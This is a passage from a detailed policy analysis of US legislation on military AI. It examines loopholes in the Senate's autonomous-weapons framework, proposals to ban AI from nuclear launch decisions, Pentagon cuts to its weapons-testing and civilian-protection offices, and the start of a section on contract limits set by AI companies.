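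The same qualification applies to the requirements for supervision, termination and manual control, which also bind the Pentagon only "to the maximum extent practicable". If engineers design the swarm to fly without a radio link because the enemy will jam it, the Army could argue that supervision during the mission is not appropriate for that design. Omitting controls would therefore be easiest to justify for the weapons that people can least control. Kelly's own bill contained both qualifications, so the committee did not add them to weaken it.

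The committee added an exclusion to the definition, under which a weapon would not count as autonomous merely because it finds and follows "a target class designated by a human operator" in the last stage of its flight. "Tanks" is such a class. Under the 2023 directive a class is too broad to count as a specific target group, so a missile that chooses one tank out of several may need senior review today and none under the framework. A separate exception covers homing weapons only if the operator has designated an individual target and the weapon does not choose between targets. That limit would serve little purpose if the definition already excluded weapons aimed at a whole class, which gives lawyers a reason to read the exclusion narrowly. It would be safer for Congress to delete the exclusion.

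The framework would also write into statute one of the loosest provisions of the 2023 rewrite, the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A supervised gun defending a robotic patrol boat, for example, would not need the statutory reviews, and a later Secretary could restore the reviews only through the directive.

The framework's most serious weakness is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest, near its end. It provides that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a military conflict or a war. The framework does not define a crisis or name an official who must declare one. The committee left out a clause in the Coons-Reed bill that would have let the under secretary postpone an updated legal review in a conflict, and it did not copy the directive's waiver.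 But the Pentagon would hardly need a waiver if it could treat the reviews as optional in wartime. Relying on this rule would arguably not count as a waiver under the directive, so Congress might not receive a notice.

The same paragraph describes the framework as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less direct oversight. It sets no end date, so the law would stay in force until Congress repealed it. A future Secretary could still use the wording to argue that the technology had matured and that officials should interpret the duties less strictly.

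Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the framework as the committee's first attempt to regulate this area, but the word "ban" in the headline overstates it. The nuclear prohibition is firmer than those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The framework prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force only when "appropriate levels of human judgment" are absent. The prohibition on surveillance of people in the United States exempts activities that follow applicable law, and the committee removed the explicit warrant requirement that Coons and Reed had proposed. A later paragraph limits the whole section to lethal weapons and lethal targeting software, so a program that only spies on people may fall outside it.

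Kelly's bill would have barred the Pentagon from fielding a weapon capable of attacking without human supervision unless the director of its independent testing office certified that the weapon was reliable and left people ultimately responsible. The committee's weaker version gave that director, or a designee, broad testing duties but no explicit power to block a weapon. The certificate would have been a better safeguard than much of the framework's general language because it would have given one named official a yes-or-no decision.

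### The House bill and the final text

The House generally took a lighter approach. Field describes its defence bill as more favourable to industry and innovation, and the Senate's as at times more rigid. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the House bill late on 4 June, the day before Trump ordered the rewrite, so members could not respond to the order in that text.

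Six weeks later, on 17 July, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Their decision to propose a separate human-oversight law suggests that they had not found a comparable rule in the House bill. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the new bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Missile defence would be exempt.

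The word "or" would let the Army comply without anyone approving each strike, because a person who watches a swarm on a screen is overseeing it. The bill's other main rule is more concrete. For five years after enactment, commanders would have to check every AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. This would catch some software errors, but it might not have protected the Iranian school, because an out-of-date list of military buildings would also count as a non-AI source.

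The Senate's own bill stalled over the summer. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a 50 to 46 vote on 14 July to move towards debating it, which fell short of the 60 votes needed.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final House-Senate text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December. It is 4,110 pages long (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The two chambers had not yet agreed on how to pass it. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding bill.

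The opening titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and a plan for army units built around drones. These provisions suggest that Congress still wants the military to have more autonomous systems, but they do not show whether negotiators kept the framework. Republican acceptance in the Senate committee improved the framework's chances, though negotiators could have kept the reviews, reduced the section to another report, or dropped it.

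The joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators set out their agreement, normally lists the provisions they rejected as well as those they adopted. If they rejected the framework, the briefing and waiver laws remain in force, because neither has an expiry date.

### Whether these rules belong in a statute

The main argument for codification is that it would require every new administration to review weapons, whatever it thought of the policy, until Congress repealed the law. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive that requirement.

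In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office also linked the two senators' bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. If Congress set the limits, public protection would depend less on which company won a contract and how hard it bargained.

Codification would also make the political compromise permanent. The framework opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. Republicans did not add this policy. The sponsors' own summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), presents it as a response to an "urgent strategic imperative". A future Secretary who wanted to slow the spread of autonomous weapons would have to work around a law that favours using more of them.

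The usual objection to codifying the directive is that legal definitions go out of date. Senator Rounds's warning about how quickly AI policies become outdated applies even more to a statute, and the exclusion for a "target class" shows how much damage a few words can do if they stay in the code for a decade. But Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so it can fix mistakes regularly, while the Pentagon took ten years to rewrite the directive. The framework also relies on several Pentagon instructions, or their successors, for details such as cybersecurity. Officials can update those instructions without a new law, but they could also weaken them.

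A better argument against codification is that commanders need discretion. Suppose a ship's three-year approval for an autonomous defensive weapon lapses during a war, just as the enemy starts using a new kind of drone. Without an exception, the crew would have to wait for an under secretary's signature, which few people would want. The senators addressed this with the passage on crises and war, but it could excuse far more than this case. A narrower exception would waive the requirement for a named weapon for perhaps 90 days, with prompt notice to Congress. The 2026 waiver law already provides most of the notice procedure.

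Presidents may also object that such a law intrudes on their role as commander in chief. The Constitution gives Congress power to raise armies, pay for them and make rules for their regulation, so this objection is fairly weak against a law on how the Pentagon reviews and tests weapons before fielding them. It is stronger against a law on how commanders may use a weapon in battle, such as Beyer's. The framework contains both kinds of rule, so a President could accept its testing requirements and dispute its prohibition on certain uses of lethal force.

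The President could do this in a signing statement, a written comment issued when signing a bill into law. It cannot remove a provision, but officials take it as guidance on how to apply one. When George W. Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees in December 2005, he wrote that his administration would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, which left open the possibility that he would not follow the ban in some cases. It is unconfirmed whether any President has objected in this way to the three laws on Directive 3000.09. An objection would probably concern secrecy, such as a claimed right to withhold the details of a waiver. A signing statement on the framework might be almost unnecessary, because the passage on crises and war already concedes much of what a wartime President would claim.

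## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Four documents issued between 2022 and 2024 committed the United States to keeping people in control of nuclear launches: a Pentagon review, a White House framework, an understanding with China and a statute. President Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026. The statute remains, but it is a statement of policy and does not prohibit anything. No law in force is known to prohibit the military from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, although a Senate committee approved such a ban in June 2026.

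### Where AI could enter a launch

Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and officers judge whether an apparent attack is real. Planners prepare options long in advance, each with its own targets. The President, who alone can order nuclear use, consults advisers and picks an option or declines them all. The military then checks that the order is genuine and sends it in code to the crews who launch the weapons. If enemy missiles are already in flight, the President may have only a few minutes.

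A rule that software must not replace the President in ordering a launch is easy to write, but it does not affect the other steps in the launch process, where a mistake can also be catastrophic. In November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. The false display set off preparations for war, even though no machine had been given a decision to make. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. AI might catch such an error sooner, but it might also produce errors that officers find harder to question. A President with a few minutes to decide would have little choice but to trust the AI.

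### The four commitments

The *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this the broadest of the four commitments, because it extends the promise beyond the launch itself to warning and advice. The Pentagon could still use AI to read sensor data, provided a person took part, but it did not specify how much that person had to understand or check. Britain, France and the United States had made much the same promise that summer in a joint paper on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

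The 2024 national security framework used nearly the same words in a prohibition on federal agencies. Like the framework's other bans, this one depended on intent, so an agency that automated one step after another to save time could have argued that it never meant to remove the human.

On 16 November 2024 Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers only the decision, so either country could automate its warning systems or its targeting without contradicting it. The two leaders signed no agreement and arranged no inspections, so the United States might not find out if China gave a computer the power to launch.

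Five weeks later Biden signed the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. A missile that launched with no human action would clearly violate that policy. Congress also mentioned checking that an order is genuine, which the other three texts do not single out. But it mentioned only executing the President's decisions, not informing them, so a fully automatic warning system could be consistent with section 1638. And because Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty, an official who ignored the policy would not be breaking a prohibition.

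### What happened after January 2025

NSPM-11, which replaced the framework, has no nuclear clause, so the public text no longer reserves any part of a launch for people. The memorandum's classified annex or the guidance due in September could still contain a nuclear rule, and the omission is not evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch.

No known order cancels the 2022 posture review, but a review describes the policy of the administration that wrote it. It is unconfirmed whether the current Pentagon still follows the sentence about a human in the loop. An administration can also change nuclear policy without publishing a full review. The House Armed Services Committee tried to address this in its fiscal 2027 defence bill, which would extend the reporting rules for posture reviews to informal "mini" reviews, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary*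 (2026). That would make Congress more likely to learn if the sentence were dropped.

Neither government is known to have renounced the understanding between Biden and Xi, and there is no confirmation that Trump and Xi have reaffirmed it. It has no expiry date, but either leader could drop it without telling the other.

Section 1638 therefore outlived the framework it echoed, partly because Trump could not cancel a law by memorandum. Its survival is weak evidence of durability, however, because a President who disliked it could disregard it and would have little reason to seek its repeal. Section 1638 is also narrower than the framework was. Among the domestic commitments, only the posture review still covers the information that reaches the President.

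### The attempts at a ban

In April 2023 three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, joined a Republican, Representative Ken Buck, to introduce the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapon that lacked "meaningful human control". The sponsors defined this as human control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use. That definition is much more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would have made it hard to claim that a person watching a screen was sufficient.

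The Senate Armed Services Committee's text of June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association calls this a categorical prohibition, and the text does not qualify it with a phrase about appropriate judgment. But it is narrower than the 2023 bill because it does not forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets.

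The nuclear clause is also in the same section as the broad passage on crises and war. Nuclear use is unlikely outside a crisis or a war, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the passage overrides the ban when a launch is most likely. The better reading is that the passage protects only the development and deployment of AI, and deploying a system is different from letting it decide to launch. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting the nuclear clause from that passage.

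Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further on 2 June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute its launch or detonation. The bill does not define "selection", but Gillibrand's definition of semi-autonomous weapons separates identifying "potential targets" from the operator's act of selecting them. Under that distinction, an analyst could use AI to find missile silos in satellite images, but a person would have to decide which silos went into a war plan. If software ranked a thousand sites and the planner accepted the first hundred, people could dispute whether the planner or the software had selected them.

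The word "execution", by contrast, could make the bill too broad. The bill borrows a statutory definition of AI that includes machines making "decisions" towards objectives set by people, and a warhead's fuze works out the moment of detonation by itself. Read literally, the bill might ban some equipment that has nothing to do with the concern behind it.

Gillibrand also put the same nuclear uses on a list of "high-consequence" applications, which the military may deploy with written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. One section therefore forbids what another lets officials approve. The ban would presumably prevail, since approval under one section does not lift a prohibition in another. If negotiators removed the ban, these uses would still be subject to a procedure set in law, including testing, legal review and 15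 days' notice to the armed services committees. In "extraordinary circumstances" the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

Another Senate bill, S. 4113, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill resembles half of Gillibrand's ban but doesn't cover targeting.

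The proposals differ most in the steps they cover:

| Text | AI decides to launch | AI carries out the President's order | AI warns of an attack | AI chooses targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 review; 2024 framework (rescinded) | Ruled out | A person must take part in critical steps | A person must take part in critical steps | A person must take part in critical steps |
| Biden-Xi understanding | Ruled out | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
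| Section 1638 | Assumes that the President decides | Human action required as policy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2023 bill | No money without meaningful human control | No money without meaningful human control | Not covered | No money without meaningful human control |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | Prohibited | Not clearly covered | Not prohibited | Not prohibited, but general reviews would apply |
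| Gillibrand's bill | Not named, though surely intended | Prohibited | May need senior approval | Prohibited |

The difference between deciding on a launch and executing it could matter. If a computer decided to launch and a crew turned the keys, the Senate committee's text would cover it, but a lawyer might argue that Gillibrand's bill did not. If the President decided and software then fired the missiles without a crew, Gillibrand's bill would forbid it, but the committee's text arguably would not. Bloomberg Law summarises the committee's text as essentially a ban on using AI "to launch nuclear weapons", which is broader than the clause itself. A ban on using AI "to decide on or execute" a launch, with an exception for ordinary guidance and fuzing, would cover both cases.

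### Whether a ban reached the final law

No ban had become law by 8 December 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the final text of the fiscal 2027 NDAA contains the nuclear clause.

The clause entered the negotiations in a fairly weak position because the full Senate had not endorsed the ban. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that as late as mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate still had only its committee's version. But the ban is the part of the framework that would burden the Pentagon least, so negotiators could easily have kept it while dropping the reviews.

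### Why it stayed a declaration

Broad agreement probably slowed the ban. No administration has publicly proposed letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so members of Congress could treat the matter as settled and spend their time on contested issues. The drafters of a declaration can also avoid difficult definitions. Everyone can support "human control" while disagreeing about whether it permits an AI that tells the President an attack is under way. Legislators writing a statute have to settle that question, and a careless answer could outlaw useful warning software.

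The first version of the American political declaration on military AI, released in February 2023, included a promise of human control over nuclear use. The version that other countries endorsed that November left it out.

A few people openly oppose keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated system able to order a nuclear response. They reasoned that faster, stealthier missiles could leave a President too little time to decide, and that an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike first. The problem is real, but automation is a dangerous solution because a false alarm like the one in 1979 could start a war before anyone had checked a second sensor. Submarines that can survive a first strike and retaliate later reduce the need to decide within minutes.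 Even the Soviet Union's "Perimeter" system, built to ensure retaliation if the country's leaders were dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Presidents have their own reason to prefer a declaration to a statute. The decision to use nuclear weapons is about as central to the commander in chief's role as any decision can be, so a President might resist a law on how to make it even while agreeing with the law's content. That objection would be stronger against a law limiting what advice the President may hear than against one that protects the President's authority by barring a machine from making the decision.

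### What a binding ban would add

A ban would matter most years before any launch, when somebody would have to design, buy and test an automatic launch system. A contracting officer or Pentagon lawyer who saw such a plan could point to the ban and refuse, whereas section 1638 would give them only a policy to argue from. A ban would matter less in a nuclear crisis, when no court could rule in time and the law could hardly stop a President prepared to break it.

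For that reason the wording should cover development, but the nuclear clauses in these proposals mostly concern use. Under the Senate committee's clause, the Pentagon could arguably build an automatic launch system and keep it switched off, and a future leader could then activate it with a single order. Gillibrand's bill comes closer to preventing this because it separately bars the development of most autonomous weapons unless Congress approves a particular system.

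Her nuclear clause and the one in S. 4113 bind only the Defense Department. Neither would stop a President from asking a commercial chatbot whether to retaliate. Congress could hardly police that conversation, but it could require the military to keep AI-generated advice out of the official briefing unless officers have checked it.

A statute could also strengthen the understanding with China. Xi cannot know whether the next President will honour what Biden affirmed in Lima, but he can read an American law, and repealing it would take a public vote in Congress. China still could not inspect American launch systems, so the law would be better evidence of American intent than of compliance.

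The warning systems need a different kind of rule. A ban on machine decisions would not cover them, and banning AI from them would give up a possible defence against false alarms. Congress could instead require independent tests of any AI that contributes to a nuclear warning, and a second source of evidence that does not depend on the same software or data. The officers in 1979 knew the attack on their screens was not real because they had such a source.

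## Safeguard offices created by law: weapons testing and civilian protection

A law that requires independent checks has little effect unless somebody has the staff and money to carry them out. Congress has written two Pentagon offices that support such checks into law. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of weapons, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence advises commanders on how to avoid harming civilians. Both still exist, but their staff could be cut without a vote in Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and over the same year the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine.

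### What the testing office does

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, trace that vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

The armed services run most tests themselves. For major programmes, the Director judges whether the tests were adequate and whether the results show that the weapon works in combat. These programmes may not move beyond a small first production run until they have completed operational testing.

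The statute, set out in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, also protects the Director's independence. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to both chambers. The Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval. Since 2002, the Director's yearly report to Congress has had to assess any waivers of testing requirements, so Congress should learn from it if the Barrier Removal Board excused a weapon from a test.

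### Why autonomous weapons need realistic tests

*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors government waste, argues that operational testing matters because a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be useless in combat. The difference between meeting specifications and working in combat is especially large for autonomous weapons. A drone might recognise nearly every missile launcher on a test range where the launchers stand in the open, but an enemy will cover them with netting, park decoys next to them and jam the drone's navigation. If the drone then mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, there may be no operator to notice.

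Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but only as policy. The testing statute is more durable, though it may not cover many autonomous weapons. It applies to programmes above certain cost thresholds, which a swarm of cheap drones might not meet, and to others that the Director or the Secretary designates.

The Pentagon also buys much new technology through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips many of the usual steps. The statute does not explicitly put this route under the Director's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier projects. The office's staff feared the services might use the route to avoid legally required tests.

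### The cuts of May 2025

In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth told the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. The figures below come mainly from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that a Senate committee requested.

| Measure | Before | After |
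|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Posts covering land warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Posts covering cyber assessment | 10 | 5, then 9 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a smaller cut, from 94 employees to 45, but the 45 includes military staff, whom the GAO figures exclude.

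The staff who remained told GAO they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know. One of these fields was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous weapons must withstand. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. When the contractors left, staff lost access to central test data for about two months.

The old deputy directors were senior executives, with roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Hegseth's order replaced them with lower-ranking staff who kept their existing jobs, and an officer determined to field a weapon may find them easier to ignore.

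The shorter oversight list is weaker evidence of harm. Some programmes left it because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO concluded that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had risen, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the replies

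Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes his argument that redundant and non-essential work was keeping the best systems from reaching troops quickly. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

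This argument has some merit. The services still test their own weapons, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But a service that has spent years on a weapon usually wants to field it, and a second opinion is most valuable when the first comes from the weapon's sponsors. Senator Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

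The Pentagon has not released a study to support the savings or to show that the office can do its job with fewer people. Warren asked for one in June 2025, and she and Norcross were still asking in August 2026. By then the Pentagon had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review behind the cuts.

Hegseth ordered an end to "non-statutory" functions, and that wording let him argue that he had left everything Congress required in place. But oversight of middle-tier projects, which include much of the newest technology, is largely non-statutory.

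### What Congress did about the testing office

The law already contained a staffing rule when Hegseth made the cuts. According to an older text of the U.S. Code, the Director "shall have sufficient professional staff" to carry out the duties set by law. The rule gave no number, so a Secretary could cut three-quarters of the posts and claim that the rest were sufficient.

Congress strengthened that clause in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. The Secretary must now ensure that each budget request is large enough for the Director to fulfil those duties, though Congress did not restore the lost posts. Until 30 September 2027, the Secretary also may not close, transfer or weaken seven named testing programmes, including those on cyber assessment and aircraft survivability. A waiver is possible only after the Pentagon sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days.

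The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. This seems hard to reconcile with the new duty to request sufficient funding, particularly as the Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons would give the office more testing to do. But what counts as "sufficient" is still a matter of opinion, and the Secretary makes the first judgment. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows a failure to meet section 904. In its own summary, GAO describes reduced capacity but does not accuse the Pentagon of breaking the law. The amount Congress will finally provide is unconfirmed.

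The public has also lost a source of information, because by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (also reported in Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Warren and Norcross say Congress always meant the public to see them. The law's wording is narrower and requires the Director, when a report is restricted, to also send Congress an unrestricted version. It does not mention a website, so the Pentagon may have withdrawn the reports without breaching the text.

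### The civilian harm plan, the instruction and the centre

Civilian protection rests on both statute and policy, which allows a closer comparison. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon published its larger reform, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, in August 2022, after press reports on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to Just Security. Congress wrote the civilian protection centre into law that December. A year later the Pentagon issued the detailed rules as an instruction, a form of internal policy one step below a directive.

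| Safeguard | Form | Who can end it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a civilian casualty policy (2018) | Statute | Congress | In force |
| Action plan (2022) | Policy | Secretary | Largely inactive, no announced cancellation |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2022) | Statute | Congress | Open with nine staff |
| Instruction 3000.17 (2023) | Policy that fulfils the 2018 duty | Pentagon leaders, if they replace it with a policy that meets the law | In force but under review |

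The plan contained 133 actions for the Pentagon to complete by the end of September 2025. They included putting specialists in the regional commands, training staff to challenge mistaken assumptions about targets, and building a database of civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly or partly met all 11 of the plan's objectives.

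That month the acting policy chief and the Army Secretary each proposed eliminating the centre or shrinking it drastically. The Army also wanted to cancel the plan and the instruction. On 29 May, two days after the order on the testing office, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Congress had not repealed it when the inspector general reported a year later.

The programme collapsed without a repeal or a public order to end it. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals. But one command had given up most of its civilian harm staff by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The plan's steering committee stopped meeting after December 2024, and the Army stopped paying for the database. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fell from ten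 people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

Some of the plan's problems were older. The inspector general found that 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and that the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Early users found the database unusable. The plan would probably have finished late under any Secretary, but these problems do not explain why work stopped.

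Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the military's own leaders wanted to keep the programme, partly for practical reasons. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions, damages alliances and gives the enemy propaganda.

### Whether nine people satisfy the law

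Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, told the inspector general that the department was complying, that it had named a senior official responsible for civilian casualty policy, and that the centre was still operating "with dedicated full-time staff". He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and said the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

The inspector general disagreed. The 2018 law requires the senior official to oversee a policy with specific contents, including uniform standards for recording and investigating allegations. The law on the centre gives it nine purposes, and the abandoned database was supposed to serve three of them. The inspector general left the recommendation open and asked what staff and tools the Pentagon would provide.

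Under Colby's reading, compliance is easy to verify because the office exists and has nine employees, but almost everything else in the statute would be optional. Wes Bryant, a former head of harm assessments at the centre whom the Pentagon forced out, told The Intercept that officials had kept "a thread of the program" so that they could say they were following the law. Bryant is a critic with a grievance, but a serving defence official agreed with him.

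The 2018 law requires a way for the public to report civilian casualties. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send its evidence to Southern Command, which had no system for receiving it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the centre. But officials told The Intercept that the centre's staff may not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the Iranian girls' school, which killed more than 150 people.

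The number of deaths caused by the cuts is much harder to estimate. In May, Central Command's chief said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The war would have killed civilians at any staffing level, and the missing database is one reason nobody can make a good comparison.

Technology has replaced some of the lost labour. The centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, and several units have asked for it. It could help planners who would otherwise skip the assessment. However, the figure measures only speed, and nine people can't check many of the results.

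Bowman and Fadel (2026) reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that in late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program after objections from top officers. Two weeks later, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had sent no delegation to a meeting of a group it co-founded. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since restored any of the program.

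If it does, the statute will have been useful after all. The centre still has a legal mandate and a few experienced staff, so a Secretary could rebuild it without a new law from Congress. New staff could also help answer Senator Gallego's question about who handles civilian harm from autonomous weapons.

### What needed Congress and what did not

The Pentagon could do nearly everything that weakened the two offices by itself.

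| Step | Who could take it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish either office | Congress | The Pentagon asked to end the duty to run the centre; the law was still in force in May 2026 |
| Cut civilian posts | Secretary | Hegseth cut the testing office by memorandum |
| End contractor support | Secretary | Hegseth gave the testing office seven days |
| Drop non-major programmes from oversight | Testing office | The whole list lost 92 programmes in a year |
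| Stop the civilian harm database | Army | The Army ended its funding |
| Put a major programme into full production without operational testing | Congress, by changing the law | No known change |
| Weaken one of the seven protected testing programmes before October 2027 | Secretary, with a plan and a 30-day wait | No known waiver |

Congress still controls the total budget, so a Secretary cannot keep an office small if lawmakers insist on funding a larger one and enforce that decision. But enforcement takes time. Hegseth ordered the testing cuts in May 2025, and many of the experts had left by the time Congress passed section 904 nearly seven months later.

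### What Congress can do about a nearly empty office

Hearings are the quickest remedy. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders at one hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." A hearing can embarrass officials and put their answers on record, but it cannot force them to hire staff.

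Letters from individual members of Congress are weaker still. Warren and Norcross, both in the minority party, sent Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office and asked for answers within two weeks. The testing statute obliges the Director to comply with requests for information from Congress or one of its committees, so the duty would apply to their questions only if a committee made the request itself.

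Audits establish facts that officials would prefer not to publish. Without GAO, outsiders would know little about the lost expertise in electronic warfare. But auditors can only recommend changes. GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy in December 2025. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, and according to Warren and Norcross it had acted on none by August 2026. Officials also refused to let the inspector general watch a meeting of the civilian harm steering committee or use its tracking tool.

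Funding is more effective when Congress attaches conditions to it. More money alone may not work. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier projects, and two years later it was overseeing about one in seven. Congress could instead withhold part of the Secretary's travel budget until the office has filled its posts. The condition should be in the text of the law, because a statement accompanying a law usually does not bind an agency the way a statute does. Lawmakers used such a statement with the 2026 spending act to order a report on the testing cuts within 60 days, and the office missed the deadline.

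A legal minimum for staffing would replace "sufficient" with a number. If the law required at least 100 civilian posts in the testing office, nobody could argue that 45 was enough. Congress would have to require that the posts be filled, since an agency can authorise a job and leave it vacant. It would also have to set qualifications, since the problem GAO identified was partly a lack of expertise. Even then, officials could ignore the staff. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's team would have sidelined a fully staffed civilian protection centre. The law would therefore also need to give the staff access to data, sites and operations.

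The most promising remedy is to make the services depend on the testing office. They already have some interest in an office that can finish its work, because a major weapon cannot enter full production without operational testing. Congress could extend that rule to middle-tier projects and to autonomous weapons of any price. An understaffed office would then delay weapons the Secretary wants, although it might instead approve them after a cursory look. The civilian protection centre lacks this leverage because no strike or weapon needs its approval.

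## Safeguards written into contracts with AI companies

AI companies can also set contract terms that limit how the military uses their models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop two such limits, and Hegseth excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. A court in California struck down one exclusion in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. OpenAI accepted a contract that allows all lawful uses and makes its limit on autonomous weapons depend on law and Pentagon policy.

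### How a usage term works

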